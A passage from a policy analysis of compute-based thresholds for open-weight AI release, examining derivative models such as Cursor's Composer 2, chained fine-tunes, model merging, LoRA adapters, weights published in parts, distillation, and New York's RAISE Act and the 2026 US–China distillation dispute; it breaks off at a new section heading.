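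For dangerous skills, though, it may be far too high. The scaling law describes models trained from scratch on general text, but a person who fine-tunes a model can choose data that teaches exactly the skill they want. Loss is an average over all the test text, so a model could become much better at one branch of chemistry while its loss hardly changed. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that small additions can matter, and cite a training method called UL2R, which greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 per cent of the original compute. Their chart of three fine-tuned model families, including Google's mathematics model Minerva, shows substantial gains from fine-tuning that took less than 10 per cent. Their proposal would leave the compute for all of these out of the total.

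The proposal is more useful for limiting paperwork. A regulator who adopted it would have to accept some models exceeding the threshold by almost 15 per cent, and would need another way to find small changes with serious effects.

### Composer 2 and its base model

Cursor, an American company that makes an AI coding tool, released Composer 2 in March 2026. The model is based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, as Moonshot confirmed in a statement that Willison quotes. Composer 2 is a rare public case of a derivative whose further training used more compute than training its base model did.

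According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company first continued pre-training on a large collection of data, mostly code, and finished this stage with a short round of fine-tuning on coding tasks. It then used reinforcement learning in copies of the environment its customers work in. The model attempted real programming problems, and Cursor adjusted all the model's weights according to the quality of the solutions. A partner company, Fireworks AI, ran the model on clusters in the United States and Europe to generate these attempts. An inspector who monitored only the chips that updated the weights would have missed the compute used to generate the attempts.

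The report doesn't give a total in FLOP, but Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Multiplying an estimate of the base model's compute by four therefore gives a rough estimate of the total.

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), gives the figures needed to estimate the base model's training compute. Moonshot trained its earlier model, Kimi K2, on 15 trillion tokens of text, then on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images to make Kimi K2.5. A further stage on long documents and videos used about 0.7 trillion tokens. With 32 billion active parameters, the estimate is 6 × 32 billion × 30.7 trillion, or about 5.9×10²⁴ FLOP. This excludes Moonshot's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, for which the report gives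 no total.

Four times the base is about 2.4×10²⁵ FLOP. Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, came out in May 2026 and starts from the same base. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that 85 per cent of the model's compute came from additional training, which implies a total of about 3.9×10²⁵ FLOP. All the FLOP figures below are estimates.

| | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
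| Share of compute from the base | – | about 25% | 15% |
| Compute added by Cursor | – | 1.8×10²⁵ | 3.3×10²⁵ |
| Cumulative compute | 5.9×10²⁴ | 2.4×10²⁵ | 3.9×10²⁵ |
| Added compute divided by base compute | – | 3 | 5.7 |

On these estimates, the base is below 10²⁵ FLOP and both derivatives are above it. Cursor's own training would exceed that threshold even without counting the base. Composer 2's added compute is nine times what the EU's one-third rule requires and about 180 times the post-training limit in MIRI's draft.

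The conclusion holds even if the quarter is only approximate, because Composer 2 would be below 10²⁵ FLOP only if the base had supplied more than 59 per cent of its compute. If Robinson's figure for the base left out the original Kimi K2 training, four times the remainder would still be about 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) reports the quarter as a share of pre-training, in which case reinforcement learning would add to the total.

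Two uncertainties are harder to dismiss. Robinson may have been comparing chip hours or money, and neither converts precisely into operations. Moonshot's undisclosed post-training could also have brought the base model itself over 10²⁵ FLOP, but only if it used about 70 per cent as much compute as all the pre-training.

The extra training made the model much better at the kind of work Cursor does. On Cursor's own test, CursorBench, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. The gain was smaller on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test. The score rose from 65.1 to 73.7 when Cursor ran both models, but the gain is less than one point if one uses Moonshot's own figure for Kimi. Cursor also found that reinforcement learning increased the chance that at least one of several attempts would succeed, which suggests that the model could solve more problems than before and was not just more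 consistent on those it could already solve. None of these tests shows whether Composer 2 is more dangerous than Kimi K2.5.

A ban on open release would not apply to either version of Composer, because Cursor sells them as a service and has not published the weights. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains that customers use Composer 2.5 through Cursor's own editor. The AI Act does cover this kind of access. If the estimates are right and Cursor offers the models in the EU, the Act would presume that they have systemic risk, and Cursor would be their provider. Composer can answer questions, write plans and search the web as well as code, so it has little in common with the Commission's examples of narrow models, such as chess programs and speech transcribers. This weakens the argument Cursor might make that a specialist coding model isn't general-purpose.

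If Cursor did upload the weights, the choice of counting method would hardly matter, since all three methods give large totals. It matters much more when many people each add a little compute.

### A chain of small additions

Suppose that a developer publishes a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone downloads it, trains it with another 30 per cent and publishes the result. A second person adds 30 per cent to that model, and so on until nine people have done the same:

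1.3⁹ ≈ 10.6

The last model has taken 1.06×10²⁵ FLOP in total, although nobody added more than a third to the training compute of the model they downloaded. The ninth person takes the total past 10²⁵ by adding about 2.4×10²⁴ FLOP. At the price Pistillo and Villalobos use, about $100 million for 10²⁶ FLOP, the ninth person's share would cost roughly $2.4 million and the first person's about $300,000. Both sums are large for a hobbyist but not for a company.

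The outcome under the EU guidelines depends on what "the original model" means. If it means the model that each person downloaded, none of the nine becomes a provider by the one-third indicator. If it means the first model in the chain, the second person exceeds the limit, because 30 per cent of the enlarged model's compute is 39 per cent of the first model's. Under that reading, people could still stay below the limit by each adding 30 per cent of the first model's compute, but it would take 32 people to reach the same total.

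Under the fallback figures, the nine could have more duties if the chain were badly documented than if everyone in it had published their figures, even though the training runs would be the same. If none of them could find out or estimate how much compute their base model had taken, each would become a provider by adding more than 3.3×10²² FLOP, and even the first person added nine times that.

The guidelines also don't say whether one person's successive additions count together. Orrick advises modifiers to keep a running total in case they do. Pistillo and Villalobos would add up instalments, but don't say whether this includes instalments by unrelated people. If it doesn't, lowering the ratio only increases the number of people needed to reach the same total. Seventeen people who each added just under 15 per cent would still multiply the compute by more than ten.

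The final model would probably be weaker than one that a single developer had designed for the same compute, because further training doesn't make the model larger and a small model gains less and less from extra text. A tenfold increase could still matter a great deal if the modifiers chose their data well.

Counting all compute from the first pre-training run, regardless of who did the later training, would put the ninth model over the limit. It would also place the whole burden on the ninth person, who did only about a quarter of the added training. A drafter could exempt people who add very little, but a file over the limit is no safer because its last modifier added only 1 per cent. For a release ban, it makes more sense to apply the cumulative limit to the file and consider the size of each person's contribution when setting penalties.

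## Merged models and adapters

A merge or an adapter can change what a model does while hardly changing its compute total, so a rule based on compute needs explicit provisions for both.

### How merging works

The simplest merge is an average. If two models have the same structure, each weight in one has a counterpart in the other, and the new weight is:

θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two old weights, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the first model's share.

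Other methods combine the changes that fine-tuning made. Subtracting the base model's weights from a fine-tuned model's weights gives a task vector, which records how much each weight changed. The merged model is the base plus a scaled sum of the task vectors. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.56 in a version fine-tuned for mathematics and 0.46 in a version fine-tuned for coding. The changes are +0.06 and −0.04. Adding half of each change to the base gives 0.51, so the merged model loses most of what either model learned at that weight.

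A method called TIES is designed to prevent this. It resets the smallest changes to zero, gives each weight the direction of its larger changes, and averages only the changes that agree. In the example it would keep +0.06 and discard −0.04. Another method, DARE, deletes a random share of each task vector and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it deletes 90 per cent of the changes, it multiplies the others by ten.

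All these methods have settings, which people often choose by trial and error. An evolutionary search automates this by building merges from many recipes, scoring them and generating new recipes that resemble the best ones. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), Akiba, Shing and colleagues combined a Japanese-language model with two English mathematics models, all descended from the same base. Their program tried 1,000 recipes on 1,069 mathematics problems in Japanese. The best merge then solved 52.0 per cent of a separate set of 250 problems, while none of its parents solved more than 30.0 per cent. A TIES merge of the same parents with untuned settings solved 4.4 per cent.

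Search also works on much larger models. In *If You Can't Use Them, Recycle Them*, Khalifa, Tan and colleagues (2024) searched for the best mixture of sixteen versions of a 104-billion-parameter model. The best mixtures used almost all sixteen, including some that did badly on the tasks in question.

### What merging gains and when it fails

The German consultancy TNG made one of the largest known merges from two models by the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 reasons at length before it answers, while V3-0324 answers more briefly. Both are mixtures of experts with 671 billion parameters. *Assembly of Experts* (Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues, 2025) describes how TNG put R1's experts (the parts it uses only for some tokens) into V3-0324 without any training. The result, R1T-Chimera, scored about as well as R1 and produced about 40 per cent fewer tokens. TNG published the weights on Hugging Face,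 and by late May 2025 the model was processing almost 5 billion tokens a day on one commercial service.

TNG also tried many other mixtures of the two models, and all of them worked. General ability changed gradually with R1's share, but one behaviour changed abruptly. Mixtures with at least 50.4 per cent of R1 usually marked off their reasoning as R1 does, while those with less generally did not. A regulator who tested one mixture could therefore be wrong about how an almost identical one behaves.

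Ordinary merges gain much less. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025), Hitit, Girrbach and Akata took four base models, each with twelve public fine-tunes, and merged random selections of the fine-tunes using six methods. Only plain addition of task vectors gave reliable gains, and with all twelve fine-tunes it beat the base model by about one percentage point on average. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) reports diminishing returns from adding more models, with gains falling roughly as 1/k, where k is the number of models merged.

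Merges can also fail badly. In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) tested 22 merges, seven of which performed far worse than the base model. One of the seven combined a mathematics model and a coding model that had scored 84.4 and 81.8 on a test of school mathematics. The merged model scored 22.0. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) merged 25 random groups of eight fine-tuned models. In two thirds of the groups, the score on at least one task fell by more than 30 per cent, and only one group kept every task within 10 per cent of its original score.

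The two teams partly disagree about why merges fail. Cao and colleagues conclude that some tasks are incompatible whatever the merging method, and that conflicts between weight changes predict little. Lee and colleagues also found that counting opposite signs does not help predict failure, but they could predict most failures from how widely the changes differed in size and direction. Of the 14 predictions they made before testing, 12 were right. Their method for repairing failed merges discards about 99.9 per cent of the combined changes. The repaired mathematics and coding merge was about as good as the base model overall, but on harder mathematics it scored 30.2, against 53.6 for the mathematics specialist, so the repair avoided the damage but did not preserve both skills.

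More training before a merge can make it fail. Lee and colleagues trained one copy of a small model on Japanese text and another on medical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, the two merged harmlessly. After another billion at a higher learning rate, which makes larger changes at each step, both copies were better in their own fields, but the merged model scored 20.3 points below the base model. A merge can still succeed after much more training. The Japanese model in Akiba and colleagues' successful merge had trained on 100 billion tokens of Japanese text. Still, Lee and colleagues' result suggests that the heavily trained derivatives a compute limit is mainly meant to cover may be among the hardest to merge.

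Unrelated models are even harder to merge because training can put the same ability in different places. The 500th unit in a layer of one model may do the same job as the 3,000th in another, so averaging the models' weights by position produces nonsense. According to *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026), nearly all the standard methods assume that the models have the same structure and started from the same weights.

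Models without a common base can sometimes be merged. *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (2026) reports that models of different sizes from Alibaba's Qwen family can be merged when one contributes only a small share, though this depends on the pair. Developers can also stack whole layers from different models. When Akiba and colleagues stacked layers from two of their models by a standard recipe, the result solved none of the Japanese problems, but a search for a better arrangement raised the share solved to 36.4 per cent.

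### Counting a shared base

Because merging works best on relatives, the parents of a merge usually share a base. Suppose that a base model took 5×10²⁴ FLOP to train, two companies each train a copy with another 10²⁴, and someone averages the results. There are two ways to calculate the merged model's cumulative compute:

- Adding the parents' totals gives 6×10²⁴ + 6×10²⁴ = 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP.
- Counting the shared base once gives 5×10²⁴ + 10²⁴ + 10²⁴ = 7×10²⁴ FLOP.

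Under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, the first method makes the merge illegal to publish and the second makes it legal.

Under the annex to the European Commission's guidelines, developers must also count the compute used to produce the weights they merge, but the annex doesn't mention the case where the merged models share a base. Counting the base's training compute once is the better reading, because the annex's general rule is to count compute that contributed to the model's abilities, and the base was trained only once.

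Adding the parents' totals also gives absurd results, because it counts shared training more than once. The base in the example is about the size of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, so merging any two fine-tunes of that model would reach the limit, even if each fine-tune had taken only an afternoon. A merge of two such merges would count the base four times. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP. If other models built from the same base took about as much, a merge of three of them would total about 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP, almost all of it the same training counted three times.

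A drafter can avoid double counting by counting each training run in a model's ancestry only once, even if several parents inherited it. Large merges could still exceed the limit. Merging six derivatives instead of two would bring the total to 1.1×10²⁵ FLOP, although no parent had more than 6×10²⁴ and the person who merged them had trained nothing. That total would also overstate what the merged model can do, because the model would not keep the full benefit of all six training runs. The AI Act lets a provider use test results to argue that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP is not among the most capable. A release ban with a fixed threshold would need a similar exception to avoid forbidding some merges that are worse than their base model.

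The guidelines are less clear about who is responsible for a merge, because averaging uses almost no compute and so never meets the one-third test. The Commission could count the second parent's training as part of the modification, but it would again have to decide whether to include the shared base. In the example with two companies, the modification would be 17 per cent of the first parent's compute without the base and 100 per cent with it.

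### Whether averaging counts as training

MIRI's draft treaty applies to processes that optimise a model's parameters by gradient-based or other search or learning methods. Copying R1's experts into V3-0324 doesn't optimise parameters, and neither does averaging two models at a ratio chosen in advance, because the process doesn't measure whether the result is better. The rules TIES follows are more complicated but just as mechanical.

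An evolutionary search, by contrast, changes the model's weights in each trial and uses the scores to choose the next one. Scher and colleagues expressly include large hyperparameter searches (searches over settings) that update parameters. The difficult case is someone who tries five merge ratios by hand and publishes the best result, which is a search in the ordinary sense but hardly what the drafters had in mind.

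The answer makes little difference under MIRI's limits, which apply to each run separately. Averaging two models with 671 billion parameters each takes about three operations per weight, or 2×10¹² in all. The search by Akiba and colleagues used more, because the program ran every merged model on the test problems. If each problem and its answer came to 400 tokens, the 1,000 trials took about 6×10¹⁸ FLOP. That is less than a thousandth of the 10²² FLOP at which the draft requires a report.

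A rule meant to cover merges therefore shouldn't depend on the word "training". It could state that combining the weights of existing models produces a new model, and that the new model's compute includes all the training runs that produced the originals.

### How adapters work

The best-known kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B, whose product it adds:

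W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, and the adapter has rank 16. A reduces the input to 16 numbers, and B expands those back to 8,192. A and B each hold 8,192 × 16 numbers, or 262,144 in total. W holds 67.1 million, so the adapter is 0.39 per cent of its size. But the low rank also means that BA can shift the layer's output in only 16 independent directions.

LoRA reduces training compute by much less than it reduces the number of trained parameters. The model must still process every token with all its weights, and the software must trace errors back through them. LoRA avoids only calculating changes to W, which takes about two of the usual six operations per parameter. Adapters take little compute mainly because people train them on little data.

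A small adapter can still make a large difference. Akiba and colleagues trained adapters on their 1,069 Japanese problems to compare them with merging. One adapter raised a mathematics model's score from 18.4 to 43.2 per cent, while fine-tuning all of the model's weights on the same problems raised it only to 33.6 per cent. The adapters also did better than full fine-tuning on the other two models.

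An adapter is in effect a compact task vector. Anyone who has the base model can multiply B by A, add the result to W and save a complete model of the original size. A rule that covers only complete models would forbid releasing that model but not the adapter.

### Models published in parts

Developers have already released fine-tuned models as weight differences for legal reasons. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA models only to approved researchers, under a licence that did not let them pass the weights on. A group of university researchers fine-tuned LLaMA to make a chatbot called Vicuna and at first published only the differences between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's. Users had to obtain LLaMA themselves and add the differences to its weights. Stanford researchers did the same with their model Alpaca. LLaMA's weights had leaked online by then, so people without Meta's approval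 could also assemble the models.

The difference file contained a number for every weight in Vicuna but could not run by itself. Vicuna had been released in the ordinary sense, because its makers had supplied everything that users could not get elsewhere. But under a release threshold applied to each file separately, the uploaded file would not have counted as a working model.

A developer could split any forbidden model in the same way, including one trained from scratch. They could generate a file of random numbers, subtract it from the model's weights, and publish both the random file and the result. Neither file would run, and each might look like noise, but adding them would restore the model. A release ban therefore needs a rule about models published in parts, even if its drafters don't care about adapters.

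### Wording a rule for parts

A rule could define a model as any set of weights that work together, and treat anyone who supplies the missing part as releasing the whole model. This would cover Vicuna and the file of random numbers. An adapter's training compute would be added to that of its base model, so if the base took 9.9×10²⁴ FLOP and the adapter 1.5×10²³, the total would be just over 10²⁵.

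This definition would burden people who share small improvements to large public models. Publishing any new adapter for a model already over the limit, such as Llama 3.1 405B, would count as releasing a forbidden model, even if the adapter only improved the model's Danish spelling. Exempting adapters for models that were lawfully public before the ban would protect this kind of sharing, but would also exempt an adapter that taught the model dangerous chemistry. An adapter made for one model often works on that model's other fine-tunes. Its publisher can't know them all, so the definition should cover only combinations that the publisher names or clearly designed the adapter for.

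Another option is to forbid supplying any component intended for a model above the threshold. This works well against people who deliberately split a model into parts, and it protects the developer of a lawful base model who did not know about the adapter. But prosecutors would have to prove intent, often against someone anonymous. Most people who share an adapter name its base model because users need to know it, and this would become evidence against them. Some would therefore omit the name, which would inconvenience honest users but barely slow down determined ones, who could often identify the base model from the adapter's dimensions. The clause should also be limited to weights, or it might cover general-purpose merging software.

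Under a capability threshold, the natural approach is to test the assembled model. Only this can distinguish the spelling adapter from the chemistry one, and it works equally well for merges. But testing is expensive. At $100 each, testing the 80,000 modified versions of Llama on Hugging Face at the end of 2024 would have cost $8 million. A thorough test for dangerous skills would surely cost far more than $100, and often more than making the adapter. Users can also combine adapters, and 20 adapters for one base allow about a million combinations. Judging by Cao and colleagues' results, most of the larger combinations would probably work badly, but nobody has shown how to pick out the dangerous ones in advance. Lee and colleagues' score takes about two minutes to calculate for a small model, but it predicts whether a merge will lose ability, and they did not test safety.

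For a compute limit, the best definition is probably the one based on working combinations, limited to those the publisher intended, with a component clause to cover people who split a model to evade the law. Testing every adapter would end most casual sharing. A regulator could require tests only when the publisher says an adapter adds skills in a listed field such as virology, but this would depend on honest descriptions.

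## Distillation from a stronger model

Distillation reuses only a teacher model's outputs, whereas a merge or an adapter reuses an earlier model's weights. A student model can therefore gain much of the teacher's ability without containing any of the teacher's weights. Compute thresholds are poorly suited to distilled models because they count the compute used to train the student but not the teacher.

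### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After the words "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 90 per cent, Sydney 7 per cent and all other tokens 3 per cent. Ordinary training would give the student only the correct word. The teacher's probabilities also show that Sydney is a fairly likely mistake, and having this extra information at every token lets the student learn from less text.

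The training software adjusts the student's weights to reduce this loss:

L = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

Here pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ is the student's. If the student gives the three options 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the loss is 0.61. It reaches its minimum, 0.39, when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Geoffrey Hinton and two Google colleagues, who popularised the method in 2015, also divided each score zᵢ by a "temperature" T before converting it:

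pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature above 1 makes small probabilities larger, so the student learns more from how the teacher ranks unlikely tokens. Developers often add the ordinary loss on the correct token.

This method requires the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which usually means running the teacher on one's own hardware. Anyone can do that with an open model. Companies that sell access through an API generally reveal a few probabilities at most.

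### Learning from written answers

Developers can also distil from text, which requires only a customer account. They collect prompts, such as maths problems and coding tasks, and send them to the teacher. They then filter the answers, for instance by checking results against known solutions or by running the code. Finally they fine-tune the student to reproduce the answers that remain, with the usual loss:

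L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and yₜ is the t-th token of the teacher's answer. This is ordinary fine-tuning on model-generated text.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, several of which describe using the output of US models to train Chinese ones. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models.

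With either method, the student starts from random weights or those of another base model, and can differ from the teacher in size and structure. Comparing their weights would therefore reveal no common ancestor.

### How much ability passes on

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 documents an unusually clear case of distillation. The company collected about 800,000 answers, roughly 600,000 of them on reasoning problems and the rest on tasks such as writing and factual questions. It used them to fine-tune six open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with no reinforcement learning. The table gives percentage scores for R1 and four of the fine-tuned models on an American mathematics competition (AIME 2024), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench).

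| Model | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student, 70 billion parameters | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student reached about nine tenths of R1's score in mathematics with a twentieth of its parameters, although R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek also trained the same Qwen base with reinforcement learning and no teacher. That version scored 47.0 in mathematics and 55.0 in science, so training on R1's answers helped much more than reinforcement learning alone. The smallest student fell much further behind, scoring 33.8 on the science questions, where guessing among the four options would score 25.

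In May 2025 DeepSeek distilled an updated R1 into Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The student scored 86.0 on the same mathematics competition, ten points more than Alibaba's own version of Qwen3-8B and close to the teacher's 91.4. On science questions it scored 61.1, slightly less than Alibaba's version and 20 points less than the teacher. Distillation seems to transfer a way of working through problems more easily than factual knowledge, which a small model has less room to store.

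A student model need not learn any of its teacher's refusals, because the student's developer chooses the training examples and can leave out every refusal. MacCarthy (2026) points out in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that distillation can remove a closed model's safety mechanisms.

### Why the teacher's training goes uncounted

Cumulative counting includes the compute used to train the student's base model, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Alibaba trained the base of the 32-billion-parameter student on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 3.5×10²⁴ FLOP. If R1's answers averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek trained on them twice, the distillation took about 1.5×10²¹ FLOP, or 0.04 per cent of the base's compute. That is too little to require a report under MIRI's draft, and far below both the EU's one-third indicator and the 15 per cent proposed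 for fine-tuning. The student's total excludes R1's training, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP.

The saving depends on someone else having trained the teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), by Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, mostly at Apple, compared distillation with ordinary training. Distillation gave better results, up to a certain amount of compute, when the teacher already existed or would serve many students. If a developer had to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training was generally the better use of the same compute.

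The EU counts a small part of the teacher's contribution. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes synthetic data generation in cumulative compute, as Pistillo and Villalobos note, and a teacher's answers are synthetic data. The European Commission applies this to data that isn't public. But generating answers takes far less compute than training the teacher. Suppose a developer obtains 16 million answers of 2,000 tokens each from a teacher with 100 billion active parameters. At two operations per parameter for each token, generating them takes 6.4×10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the EU's systemic risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Reaching the threshold would take 50 trillion tokens. If the teacher is closed, the developer would also have to guess its size to estimate the compute.

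A broader reading is possible. According to a law firm's commentary, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the guidelines count the original model's compute as well as the compute used for distillation when determining whether a smaller variant is general-purpose. This makes sense for a company that shrinks its own model. It is much less clear whether the Commission would apply the same principle to the systemic-risk threshold, or to a rival that had only bought the original model's answers. If it did, every model distilled from one above 10²⁵ FLOP would also be above the threshold.

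### Two proposals for covering students

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and related methods let developers reach a given level of ability with as little as a tenth of the compute. They propose that regulators either cover every student model whose teacher is above the threshold or lower the threshold for student models.

The evidence for the estimate is old. DistilBERT and TinyBERT, two of the students Pistillo and Villalobos cite, date from 2019, and Orca and MiniMA from 2023. Some of the evidence doesn't concern language models, such as a 2018 experiment in which already trained agents helped a new one match the usual performance in about a tenth of the training steps. The figures also measure different things. TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, while MiniMA took 50 times less compute than its teacher, and neither ratio shows that the student performed as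 well as its teacher. Their comparison of models with equal performance, which uses data from 2023, found that the best distilled models needed 60 per cent less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction.

If the ban covered every student of a teacher above the threshold, a developer could not get around it by keeping the teacher private and publishing a student below the threshold. But training on any amount of the teacher's output would bring a model under this rule. If o1 were above the threshold, the rule would cover the model the Shanghai researchers trained on 5,000 of its answers, and even a tiny spam filter trained on 200. It might also cover almost any new language model, because recent web pages contain so much text written by large models.

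A minimum number of answers would not separate trivial cases of distillation from serious ones. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on only 1,000 problems, with reasoning generated by a Google model. The Qwen model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7 to 56.7, partly because they made it reason for longer before answering.

The other proposal divides the threshold by the compute saved, so the EU's limit would fall from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP for students. The spam filter would still be under the limit, but no single factor fits all tasks. The smallest R1 student, whose base took roughly 2×10²³ FLOP, scored three times as high in the mathematics competition as OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4o's compute, but if it was 10²⁵ FLOP, the student did better with about a fiftieth as much. In science, GPT-4o scored 49.9 and the student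 33.8, so there was no saving. Part of the difference in mathematics is because GPT-4o doesn't reason at length before answering, but a regulator would still have to choose one factor for both subjects.

A lower threshold would also create a sharp boundary. A company could legally publish a model trained with 3×10²⁴ FLOP, but not the same model after fine-tuning on a few thousand answers from a teacher. The smallest R1 student could be published legally under either threshold.

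### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature adopted something close to the first proposal, with a minimum cost to exclude small projects. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. It also included any model distilled from one, if the student's own compute cost exceeded $5 million. Under the Act, a large developer could not deploy a frontier model when deployment carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and letting others copy or modify the model counted as deployment. As passed, it was therefore a conditional ban on open release that also covered distilled models.

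The clause would have covered very few of them. It counted only the cost of the final training run, at cloud prices. At the price Pistillo and Villalobos use, $5 million buys about 5×10²⁴ FLOP, whereas distilling R1 into the 32-billion-parameter model would have cost around $1,500. The Act also defined distillation as supervised learning that gives a smaller model "similar or equivalent capabilities" to those of the larger one. A developer might argue that a student which matched its teacher only in mathematics did not meet this definition. If the teacher was closed and its size unknown, the developer could seldom prove or disprove that the student was smaller. The clause also did not cover a model distilled from another distilled model, because the teacher itself had to have exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

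Even if a student model met the definition, its developer might have had no duties. The duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so they didn't cover a company whose only frontier model was a student that cost $6 million to train.

The legislature later removed the distillation clause and the ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms. Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The replacement text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), adopts the cumulative compute count in California's SB 53, which covers later changes to a "preceding foundation model". Distillation doesn't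 change the teacher, so the teacher's compute isn't counted. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### The 2026 dispute over American models

While New York was dropping its clause, American AI companies were asking the federal government to act against distillation. In February 2026, according to Just Security, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed large-scale attempts to extract their models' abilities. Anthropic said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. In April the White House made similar accusations. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued that distilled models' abilities might not hold up as American companies got better at detecting and blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

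Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the company's position in July. Anthropic proposed safety tests instead of a ban on open weights. It also wanted the government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and to act against industrial-scale distillation. Amodei objected that distillation lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. He thought it could bring them within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it. He considered it far less relevant whether they then published the weights. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its models, but DeepSeek's results with R1 support the technical claim that distillation saves compute.

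In September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published a joint advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models, often through resellers that hid who the customer was. The agencies wrote that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and they called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the distilled data. They advised American companies to detect suspicious accounts, share intelligence, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers.

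Some of the details are hard to reconcile with release dates. The agencies list Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But R1 came out in January 2025, a month before Claude 3.7, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed in August and September. DeepSeek might have used the listed models to train later versions of its models, but it couldn't have used them for the original ones. The models that Moonshot allegedly distilled include gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published under a permissive licence.

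China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations had no legal basis. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry argued that distillation is a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

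The American agencies also accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. They object to the scale of the campaigns and to how the companies gained access, which the ministry hardly addressed in its reply. AsiaOne reported that Chinese officials at talks in Chengdu in July had said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but had made no concrete commitments. A US official called distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

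### Access to the teacher and release of the student

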